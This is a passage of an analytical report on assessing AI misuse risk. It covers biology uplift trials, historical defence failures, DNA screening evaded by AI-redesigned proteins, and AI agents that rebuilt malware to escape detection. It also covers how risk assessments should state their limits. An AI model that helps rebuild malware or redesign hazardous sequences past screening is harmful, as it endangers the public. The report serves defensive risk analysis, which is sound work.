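The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their median forecasts were a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. The generalists with strong forecasting records were closest, at 16% and 8%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

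AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with AI, 69% grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it. Using results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made completing the three main tasks 1.3 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.35.

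The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing all three tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without, but far fewer people succeeded.

The result can still be used in Righetti's calculation (he was also a senior author of the trial). If AI makes laboratory success 1.3 times as likely for everyone except the PhD biologists, and nothing else changes, the yearly risk rises from 0.15% to about 0.17%. Even at 2.35 times, it rises only to 0.20%, because most of the baseline risk comes from the biologists. Righetti's scenario requires AI to raise the share of graduates who succeed by 10 percentage points. A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts the success rate with AI between 10 points lower and 7 points higher than without it. The tasks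 and participants don't match his exactly, but this is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 fell short of his threshold.

### How much the forecasts moved

Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 people learned the result and answered again. They had estimated the chance that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident. After seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

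That is a modest change after such a surprising result, but it seems reasonable. The trial measured how AI helps beginners with laboratory work. It didn't cover trained scientists, laboratory accidents or the number of people who want to cause an epidemic, all of which contribute to the risk the forecasters were estimating.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked forecasters for their estimates if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median for an outbreak was then 0.7%, slightly more than double their earlier estimate. Righetti's sevenfold rise follows from a smaller gain of 10 percentage points. His rise is larger partly because he covers only deliberate attacks by individuals, where help for beginners matters most. The laboratory test in his scenario is also harder, since people must make a whole influenza virus.

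### Newer models and newer trials

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the study ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Much stronger systems have come out since, including Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. Participants got stuck on assembling DNA partly because the AI models often gave them wrong sequences and materials, and later models may make fewer such mistakes.

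Beginners may also get better at using AI. Participants in the trial had only four hours of training in it, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to check their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. But heavier users of AI did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not help much. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack, because it provided the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately.

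Another trial, published in the same month, found a much bigger effect on computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* reports that beginners with AI had about four times the odds of answering correctly, with accuracy rising from about 5% to over 17%. On the virology troubleshooting test from the experts' survey, beginners with AI averaged 28%, compared with 5% for people who had only the internet. This is consistent with Active Site's result, since people can get better answers and still fail at lab work.

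Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would be more useful for forecasting current risk than the 2025 result. The Forecasting Research Institute discussed a repeat only as a possibility when it published its results. After learning the 2025 result, its forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. But forecasts about AI and biology have been wrong in both directions. The experts in the earlier survey underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists on a test, while the later forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory.

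### The unmeasured link between scores and harm

The method's main strength is that other people can check and change each assumption. Anyone who thinks Righetti overestimates the number of willing attackers can enter a lower figure in the online version of his calculation and see the effect. Readers can also see that only a third of the increase he calculates comes directly from the imagined laboratory trial. They can't do either with a company's statement that its new model poses a "moderate" risk.

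But a clear assumption can still be wrong, and running more simulations won't correct it. Righetti's calculation and SaferAI's both rely on expert judgement to link an AI model's score to the resulting harm. The Active Site trial measured part of that link, the effect on beginners' laboratory work, and the experts' guesses were far too high.

Most safety tests aren't designed to provide this link. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 of them in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harms. The researchers point out that halving a model's score for toxic answers doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

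Yu and colleagues suggest combining test results with data on what people actually ask:

harmful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests of that kind

In one test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a collection of real conversations, such requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of the total. Multiplying each share by the fraction of requests the model did not refuse gives about 11 harmful answers about self-harm per million requests and 69 hateful or toxic ones, a sixfold difference that the refusal rates alone would not show. This is a useful way to combine usage records with tests, but it measures harmful answers rather than injuries or losses.

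For common crimes, researchers could check the rest of the link between test results and crime against later events. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before new trials and compare them with the results. In one of their scenarios, they also predict that once AI solves all of BountyBench, ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks in which they both lock and steal a victim's data. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large, but they would find it harder to show that AI caused it, because new AI models appear every few months while criminals' methods and companies' defences also change.

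## Defences built for known threats that later failed

Companies and governments also use records of past attacks to design safeguards. A defence is fitted to current threats if its designers used past attacks to decide what it should look for or how people should respond. Examples include spam filters and the classifiers that AI companies tune to the accounts they have banned. A fitted defence can work well for years and then fail. The threat may change independently of the defence, for example because of a new technology. Attackers may find a way round the defence. Or the designers' record may have been too short or too narrow to include a threat that already existed.

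A defence that stops 95% of familiar attacks and 20% of unfamiliar ones will stop about 94% overall if 1% of attacks are unfamiliar. If a new technology raises that share to 30%, the defence will stop only 72.5%. If attackers find out what gets through and all switch to unfamiliar attacks, it will stop 20%. If 30% of attacks had been unfamiliar from the start but nobody had recorded those attacks, the defence would have stopped 72.5% all along, while its designers believed it stopped close to 95%. Better records would have helped only in this last case.

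### Airlines that expected hijackers to negotiate

Before September 2001, American flight crews learned to cooperate with hijackers. *The Four Flights*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, traces this training, called the Common Strategy, to the early 1980s. The Federal Aviation Administration consulted airlines and the FBI and drew on the record of past hijackings. Hijackers had mostly wanted asylum or the release of prisoners, and the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully. The training therefore advised crews not to try to overpower hijackers, but to land as soon as possible and play for time, on the assumption that "suicide wasn't in the game plan".

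The 9/11 Commission's *The Aviation Security System and the 9/11 Attacks* describes a computer program that picked out passengers who might be dangerous. On September 11 the airlines selected nine of the 19 hijackers for extra scrutiny, most of them through this program. But the FAA thought the main danger came from bombers who wanted to survive, so the extra scrutiny applied only to checked bags. In two cases airline staff held the bags until the hijacker had boarded, which protects only against a bomber who won't board with the bomb.

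The focus on bombs made sense given the record. The last major attack on an American airliner, over Lockerbie in 1988, was a bombing, and bombs on aircraft had killed far more people than hijackings. No American airliner had been successfully hijacked or bombed for more than a decade. Many officials took this as proof that checkpoint screening worked, although government auditors had been reporting serious weaknesses in it for 20 years.

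Three things contributed to the failure of hijacking defences on 11 September 2001. The threat changed in the late 1990s, when al-Qaeda's leaders decided to use airliners as weapons instead of bargaining chips. Their agents then took flights to observe the security system and adjusted the plan accordingly. The record of past hijackings was also too narrow, because no terrorist had ever piloted a hijacked airliner in an attack. Part of the failure had nothing to do with defences being built for known threats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suicide Hijacking Idea Was Ignored*, at least two of the hijackers were on terrorist watch lists weeks before the attacks, but nobody gave their names to the FAA.

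Several people had foreseen this kind of attack. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its final report, recounts that a captured bomb plotter told Philippine authorities in 1995 that he had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it, partly because it seemed too unrealistic. In August 1999 FAA analysts listed a suicide hijacking as one possible scenario. They judged its likelihood by what earlier hijackers had wanted, and called it "an option of last resort" because dead hijackers couldn't bargain for the release of prisoners.

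The 9/11 Commission argues that analysts should have worked out how al-Qaeda would plan an attack like 9/11, though not that anyone should have predicted the date or the targets. They would soon have noticed that the plot needed a suicide attacker who could fly a large jet, and could then have asked the FBI to watch for suspicious flight students. In late August 2001 the CIA's leaders were briefed on such a student under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but this had no effect on warnings because nobody had told them what it might mean.

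### British plans for an influenza pandemic

Britain's preparations for a pandemic are a simpler example of defences based on a narrow record, because a virus can't study a government's plans. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, concludes that the country "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. With only three events, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.8%. The count is also debatable, since Hallett's list of past outbreaks includes a fourth, in 1977–78, that killed about 700,000 people worldwide. For new diseases other than influenza, planners based their worst case on SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003.

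Britain's 2019 national risk assessment put the worst case for pandemic influenza at 820,000 deaths. For any other new disease the worst case was 200 deaths, and the planners assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. By June 2023, Covid-19 had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain, over a thousand times the 200 in that scenario. The scientific advisers behind the scenario had warned that they couldn't estimate the likelihood or impact of anything worse, but the planners treated it as the worst that could happen.

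Britain's pandemic planners inferred that a plan for influenza would work for any pandemic, and that nobody could stop a pandemic from spreading, so their plan was mostly about coping with illness and death. At the start of 2020, Britain had no testing and contact-tracing system that it could quickly expand, and the government virtually abandoned its 2011 pandemic strategy as soon as it had to use it.

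Hallett thinks the risk was foreseeable, and one of her expert witnesses said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet". Existing records showed that SARS had killed about a tenth of the people known to have caught it but spread poorly, while other coronaviruses spread easily but caused mild colds. A planner who treated severity and spread as separate properties could have imagined a coronavirus that was fairly severe and spread fairly easily. Such a virus may even have caused the 1889 pandemic, although scientists aren't sure.

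In the planners' defence, influenza was the biggest predictable threat from infectious disease, and Hallett says it still is. She also accepts that nobody could reasonably expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government office responsible for the risk assessment, told the inquiry that her office didn't have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. But working through one more, with a death toll between 200 and 820,000, would have been enough to show that the country had no plan for it.

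### Malware that attackers rebuild

Early antivirus programs relied on signatures, patterns of code taken from known malicious programs. Their designers inferred from past infections that the next victim would receive the same program. That is often true of malware sent to millions of people, but a signature may not match a program with different code. In 1990 Mark Washburn, an American programmer, demonstrated the problem with a virus that changed its own code each time it spread. Security companies responded by adding tools that examine what a program does, but in 2014 an executive at Symantec, one of the largest of these companies, estimated that antivirus software caught only about 45% of attacks.

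Signatures were still useful because they cost attackers time and money. Spies used a custom tool until defenders found it and built a signature, and then had to make another. If an attacker always starts rebuilding when the defenders start blocking, then

share of time undetected = time to detect ÷ (time to detect + time to rebuild)

With invented numbers:

| Time to detect | Time to rebuild | Share of time undetected |
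|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 30 days | 25% |
| 10 days | 1 day | 91% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 day | 25% |

When the attacker becomes 30 times faster, the defenders must do the same to get back to where they were.

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, seems to be trying to stay ahead of detection. Anthropic reports that the group's AI agents rebuilt any malware that security products detected and prepared each new version for live operations, and that people stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. Some of the malware also stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates, so a new signature might not have reached the computer even if defenders had released it quickly. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group.

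Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now get round traditional detection faster than defenders can build it, "at least in theory". The qualification matters because automating its rebuilding doesn't prove that the group stayed ahead of every security company. Signatures were also irrelevant to much of what the group did. It got into email accounts mainly by tricking people into approving access through genuine sign-in procedures, which leaves no malicious program on the victim's computer for a signature to match.

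It was easy to foresee that attackers would rebuild their tools, and models of adaptive attackers would predict it too, but it was much harder to foresee when rebuilding would come to take little effort. The GTG-20006 case does not show that signatures were a mistake, because a company that gave them up would be exposed to all the old malware that other criminals still use.

### DNA screening that researchers tested first

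Researchers found the weakness in DNA screening before anyone is known to have exploited it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. The designers had databases of these sequences and inferred that a dangerous order would resemble something in them. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that in a blind test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences it was supposed to flag.

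The threat changed when scientists developed AI tools for designing proteins, largely in the hope of finding new medicines. These tools can rewrite much of a protein's sequence while aiming to preserve its function. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder what they could do with known toxins. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann organised a test with DNA companies and makers of screening software, and published the results in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) reports that the researchers generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and that the screening software didn't consistently catch them.

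In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says the team worked confidentially with its partners for ten months on tests and patches, and announced the problem only once the patches were in wide use. According to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, the patched software flagged 97% of the redesigned proteins. The team later gave four patched tools a harder test, described in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two.

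The researchers did this work on computers, and Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says only that the redesigned proteins might keep their biological function. The test therefore showed that screening failed to detect them, not that anyone could have ordered a working toxin. Patches also do nothing about suppliers that don't screen properly. The MIT researchers who ordered DNA from the 1918 flu virus got past most suppliers without AI, and such poor screening may well be the bigger gap.

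Horvitz found this weakness by asking what a new tool could do to an existing defence. Records of misuse could not have led him to it, because no such misuse was known. He expects the software to need regular updates from now on, much as Windows does.

### How much of this is hindsight?

People hold inquiries into defences that failed. If 1,000 defences built for known threats are in use and ten of them fail badly in a decade, there may be ten reports on the failures and none on the other 990. The four cases above can therefore show how such defences fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

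Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The 9/11 Commission quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about Pearl Harbor that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that there had been tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings about terrorist threats. If there were 100,000 and officials had treated one in a thousand as urgent, they would have had 100 plots to prepare for.

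Some defences built for a known threat have kept working against it. In 1973, after a wave of hijackings, the United States made airline passenger screening compulsory, and hijackings then fell sharply. An agreement with Cuba, where many of the hijackers had wanted to go, probably helped. Even on September 11, the screening for guns may have worked. The 9/11 Commission's staff found no good evidence that any of the hijackers had a gun. Their main weapons were knives with blades under four inches, which the rules allowed.

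Governments have also made costly preparations for threats that never came. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, the US government feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. Doctors vaccinated more than 40 million Americans, but the pandemic didn't arrive, and the government stopped the campaign after some recipients developed a rare form of paralysis. In 2009 a different swine flu did cause a pandemic, but a mild one. Britain officially recorded 457 deaths, while the planners' worst case for influenza was hundreds of thousands. Hallett says it had a smaller impact than a typical flu season. Cutting the pandemic budget in 2010 would therefore have looked sensible for the next ten years.

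It is fairer to judge the designers by how much money and effort each missing precaution would have taken, given what they knew. The 9/11 Commission accepts that reorganising the country's air defences against an attack that had never happened would have been a "tough sell". But the FAA could have searched the passengers its program had already selected, or warned crews that a hijacker might intend to crash the plane. These steps would have been worth taking even if a suicide hijacking had seemed very unlikely, so it's reasonable to criticise the FAA for not taking them.

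### The case for preparing for present threats

Present threats are certain, and money spent on unlikely threats can't be used against them. A former head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center argued this a few months before September 2001. He thought it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" attacks, because they didn't account for most of the terrorism the United States was likely to face or most of the harm terrorism caused.

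The analyst was right about most of the terrorism. Before September 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. Clarke said some in the government saw al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. At that rate, it would have taken more than 200 years to kill as many people as died on September 11. But the analyst was wrong about the harm, because deaths from terrorism have a heavy tail.

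The argument is stronger when a defender knows how to reduce a common harm. Suppose a company could spend $1 million on a familiar type of fraud and prevent $3 million in losses. It could instead spend the money preparing for an attack nobody has seen, which would cause $1 billion in losses, and reduce those losses by a tenth. Preparing for the attack is the better use of the money only if the chance of the attack is above 3%. If the company can think of ten such attacks, each with a 0.5% chance, it shouldn't prepare for any of them separately. But a $1 million measure that would cut the losses from any of the ten by a tenth would be worth buying.

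The reinforced cockpit doors that airlines fitted after September 2001 are close to a general defence, since they keep hijackers out whatever the hijackers' aims. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain and then crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board. This threat was already known, since a pilot had probably crashed an EgyptAir flight on purpose in 1999. Even a general defence can therefore be designed too closely around the last disaster, as these doors were designed to stop attackers who start outside the cockpit.

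AI companies have good reason to tune their safeguards to present misuse, as Anthropic did after studying its banned accounts. Most attackers in the near future will probably resemble recent ones, so this should prevent more harm in that period than the same effort spent on an imagined attack. But companies would be wrong to treat a high catch rate against familiar attackers as evidence of safety against new ones, which is how aviation officials treated their quiet decade.

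### What the better outcomes had in common

The DNA case went best, and it was the only one in which somebody tested the defence against a threat that nobody had yet seen. Hallett recommends something similar for government, with outside "red teams" regularly challenging officials' plans. But tests help only if people act on the results. Auditors had tested airport checkpoints for 20 years and published the weaknesses they found in reports that al-Qaeda could read.

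Fixing defences quickly probably mattered as much. The DNA screening team needed ten months to develop its tests and patches. In 1996 Congress told the FAA to start certifying the companies that ran airport checkpoints, and the FAA still hadn't finished the rule five years later. The fastest fix happened on United Flight 93. After learning by phone that other hijacked planes had hit buildings, its passengers abandoned the Common Strategy, which had been in place for about 20 years, and attacked the hijackers little more than an hour after the first crash.

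The evidence on layered defences is more mixed. Airline security had seven layers, and the hijackers got past all four that the commission examined. Bag checks and crew training both depended on the assumption that attackers wanted to live. If each of four layers misses 20% of attackers and they fail independently, only one attacker in 625 gets through. But suppose all four layers depend on the same assumption, and none of them stops the 10% of attackers who don't fit it. About 10% of attackers then get through, more than 60 times as many.

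DNA suppliers can combine safeguards that have less in common. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes customer checks as an independent safeguard against deliberate misuse. A redesigned sequence may get past the screening software, but it doesn't help a customer prove that they work for a real laboratory. The paper warns that these checks can't replace sequence screening, since someone with a genuine job may also mean harm.

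A defence that covers more threats usually raises more false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, a standard tool for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of the results wrongly flagged a similarity to a pathogen or toxin. Hallett adds that repeated false alarms make people cynical about real ones. A defence broad enough to catch unfamiliar threats may therefore fail because its users learn to ignore its alarms.

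These cases are weak evidence for any general rule. Only the DNA case combines testing against unseen threats with quick repair, and no real attacker is known to have tried the patched software. The team that retested the patches had also helped to create them. Software is much easier to fix than a health service or the training of thousands of pilots, so the good result may be due more to the type of defence than to how people managed it. The argument for independent layers is mostly arithmetic and depends on the assumption that the layers are independent.

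Better evidence would come from choosing a few hundred safeguards before anyone knows how they will turn out, and following them for several years. Researchers could then compare the failure rates of safeguards that outsiders had tested with new kinds of attack and safeguards that nobody had tested this way. To count failures fairly, researchers would need the designers to state in advance which threats each safeguard covers and what would make it out of date.

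## How to state the limits of a risk assessment

People who assess a risk, like those who design a safeguard, can say in advance what would make their work out of date. Suppose an AI company writes in March that "current evidence suggests low risk" from misuse of its models. In December, a hospital's head of security reads this and wonders whether it still applies. She can't tell which models the company meant, whether it was considering extortion gangs or foreign spies, whether it would have noticed an attack on a hospital, or whether "low" means one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

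What she is missing are the assessment's validity limits, the conditions under which its conclusion holds and outside which nobody should rely on it. A usable statement of those limits specifies:

- the models and dates it covers
- the actors and harms in view
- what the monitoring could have detected
- the safeguards it assumes
- a probability, usually as a range
- how much confidence the evidence deserves
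- the events that would void the conclusion, and a date on which it expires anyway

The company already knows most of this, so writing it down takes little effort. The hard parts are the probability, the confidence and the list of events.

### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how much to trust the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. Suppose two analysts each think that 20% of banned attackers will open a new account within a week. The first followed up 1,000 bans and found 200 returns, and the second followed up five and found one. If each then follows up five more bans and all five attackers return, the first analyst's estimate rises to 20.4% and the second's rises to 60%. Only the first analyst had good reason to be confident in the original estimate. A high likelihood is a reason to add safeguards, and low confidence is a reason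 to collect more evidence and check again soon.

American intelligence agencies have rules for expressing uncertainty, partly because of their flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, the estimate used terms for confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress ordered the agencies to evaluate how well their analysts express uncertainty, and rules followed in 2007. *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as ICD 203, is a later version of those rules from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies.

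Analysts who describe a likelihood in words must choose from seven bands. "Almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20% and "unlikely" 20–45%, so an "unlikely" attack can have nearly even odds. They also must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack this year is unlikely" would have to be split into something like "An attack this year is unlikely. Our confidence in this judgement is high because three independent sources support it."

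ODNI also expects analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on, explain what follows if those assumptions are wrong, and name signs that would change their judgement. When analysts do change their judgement, they should say what new information or reasoning led to the change. These practices would suit an AI company's risk report.

The seven bands suit catastrophes less well because they don't go below 1%, so statements about tail events need numbers. Righetti's central estimates for an epidemic started by a few individuals were 0.15% a year now and about 1% with much more capable AI. The bands have no term for the first estimate, and the second is at the very bottom of "almost no chance". An analyst who used only words would hide a sevenfold rise in the risk of an epidemic that could kill millions of people.

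### What developers promise the EU

The EU comes closest to requiring a full validity statement. Developers can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, requires signatories to explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable before they release it. They must also describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.

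The developer has to update the report if one of those conditions occurs. It must also do so if the model's abilities change (through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer), if people start using the model in very different ways, if a serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one, or if there is new evidence that the original tests were misleading. For its most capable models, a developer has to send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a better one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a model already judged safe.

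Signatories also have to leave a safety margin. It should allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and attackers who get round the safeguards. Signatories should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. This last rule would be very useful if enforced, because a developer whose last three assessments were too optimistic would have to leave a larger margin in the fourth.

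The code is weaker on precision. A developer can give its risk estimate as a single word such as "moderate", and its deadline for most updates is only "a reasonable amount of time". The developer also chooses most of the conditions that would void its assessment. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public may see only a summary.

The listed grounds for an update also don't explicitly include a rival's release of an open-weight model, although a developer could add this ground itself. The drafters clearly knew that such a release matters, because elsewhere in the code they exempt a developer from securing a model against theft once a more capable model is available for anyone to download.

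Someone also has to notice when a condition has occurred. The experts who led the drafting wrote that at the AI Office it is "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and asked for a special unit to do it. Until that unit exists, the office depends heavily on developers to report when their own assessments have failed.

### Triggers in the companies' own frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that describe which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards. One such capability in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is significantly helping people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thinks the developer of a model that could do this should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which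 assess its models at the time of publication.

A model reaches OpenAI's "high" cyber threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's comparable threshold applies to models that help with high-impact cyberattacks that would add expected harm "at severe scale". Both thresholds appear in a report on cyber risk by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. The Forum acknowledges that several thresholds depend on words like "significant" or "meaningful", so developers still have to decide how much help meets them.

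The companies also differ in what prompts them to reassess a model. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised a new assessment if it released a model's weights, let users fine-tune the model or added major features, but only if the old assessment no longer reasonably applied. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on early-warning tests, with an alert level set low enough that a model shouldn't reach the dangerous level before the next round.

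Some triggers lead to weaker safeguards. In the same 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because a developer that pauses by itself might let less careful ones set the pace of development. This is partly reasonable, since a company's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the total risk has risen in that situation, and a reader who sees only that the company has relaxed its rules could conclude that it has fallen.

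Testing schedules can change too. Anthropic (2026) reports in its change log for the policy that it once finished a round of tests three days late, and that in October 2024 it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its teams wouldn't rush. Careful tests are worth waiting for, but with a longer interval, the results are older by the time the next ones arrive.

### Arguments that show what they depend on

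A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write them for oil rigs, aircraft and nuclear plants. A safety case for an AI model might start from the claim that its release won't significantly increase the number of people who can shut down a hospital. Two claims would support this, that the model can't complete such an attack in tests and that the safeguards would stop most people who tried. If a later test shows that the model can complete the attack, readers can see that the whole case now depends on the safeguards. The developer should state what observation would disprove each supporting claim next to that claim.

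Google DeepMind has said it reviews safety cases before releasing models that reach its thresholds, and Anthropic's "strong argument" is a looser version of the same idea. The main danger is that the people writing a safety case start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006 a fuel fire brought down a British Nimrod surveillance plane over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the plane was safe because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years. Because they relied on that record instead of making an argument, the safety case added almost nothing.

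### What critics say about current practice

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that frontier safety practices often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. It also finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without such a list, an organisation can't say which misuses its assessment leaves out.

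Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy has drawn more specific criticism. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the new Risk Reports but says they still depend largely on the company's own account of itself. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, though it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that nobody will keep. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, arguing that the rewrite broke promises that people had based important decisions on, and that flexibility is now the policy's basic design principle.

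Both criticisms seem fair. A company will learn things that justify changing its triggers. But outsiders need to know whether it changed a trigger because it learned something or because it was about to hit it, so the company should announce changes well before a trigger is close and keep reporting against the old one for a while.

A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has reached a threshold. It concerned AI's effect on AI research rather than misuse, but the same problem could arise with any capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI itself. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, concluded from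 METR's new study of Anthropic that the company had probably crossed the threshold already. She added that she hadn't worked on the study or seen the full version.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Few outsiders could therefore verify the assessment, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence. This is much better than saying nothing, because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

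Anthropic had already partly addressed this ambiguity. In February 2026 it admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to write the risk report required at that threshold whenever a new model was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. When it's unclear whether a threshold has been reached, it's often easier to act as if it has than to argue about it.

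### How fast does an assessment age?

An assessment needs an expiry date as well as triggers, because nobody will notice every change that matters. METR's measurements give a rough idea of how soon that date should be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, so

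growth after t months = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

At that pace, the time horizon grows 1.8 times in three months, 3.2 times in six and tenfold in a year. If a leading model has changed, signatories of the EU code must normally update their report on it at least every six months. British offshore oil operators must thoroughly review their safety cases at least every five years. Over five years, the time horizon would grow about 100,000-fold if the pace could last that long.

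The same relation gives an expiry date if a company can say what level would worry it:

months until expiry = 3.6 × log₂(worrying level ÷ current level)

In November 2026, METR put the longest time horizon of any public model at 27 hours. If a company wanted a new assessment once that figure reached 100 hours (a level invented for this example), it would have 6.8 months until then.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), helps show how uncertain this expiry date is. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried, which would put the expiry date between 6.1 and 7.5 months away. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the model's true time horizon is 62 hours instead of 27, the company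 has only two and a half months. Measuring the current model well is therefore much more important than refining the estimate of the trend.

Cotra's own forecasts are a good example. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, she called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR had just estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. But the 95% range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the current pace. METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to her January forecast, although METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

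### Why task length is only a rough guide

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks whose answers a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Attackers need judgement too, for example to choose victims who will pay.

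How useful a 50% success rate is depends on the crime. Someone scanning thousands of websites for a known flaw can tolerate failing half the time, but a spy inside a ministry's network may get only one chance. Task length also leaves out motives, materials and defences. A tenfold increase in task length may change nothing if one step still blocks an attack, but if it lets attackers get past that step, the number of successful attacks may rise far more than tenfold.

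Misuse can also change when the length of tasks that models can complete does not, as it did when criminals copied the agent set-up that GTG-1002 had used for espionage. METR's trend is therefore useful for deciding when to reassess risk, but it does not justify multiplying a risk estimate by ten after a year.

### A validity statement for the 832 accounts

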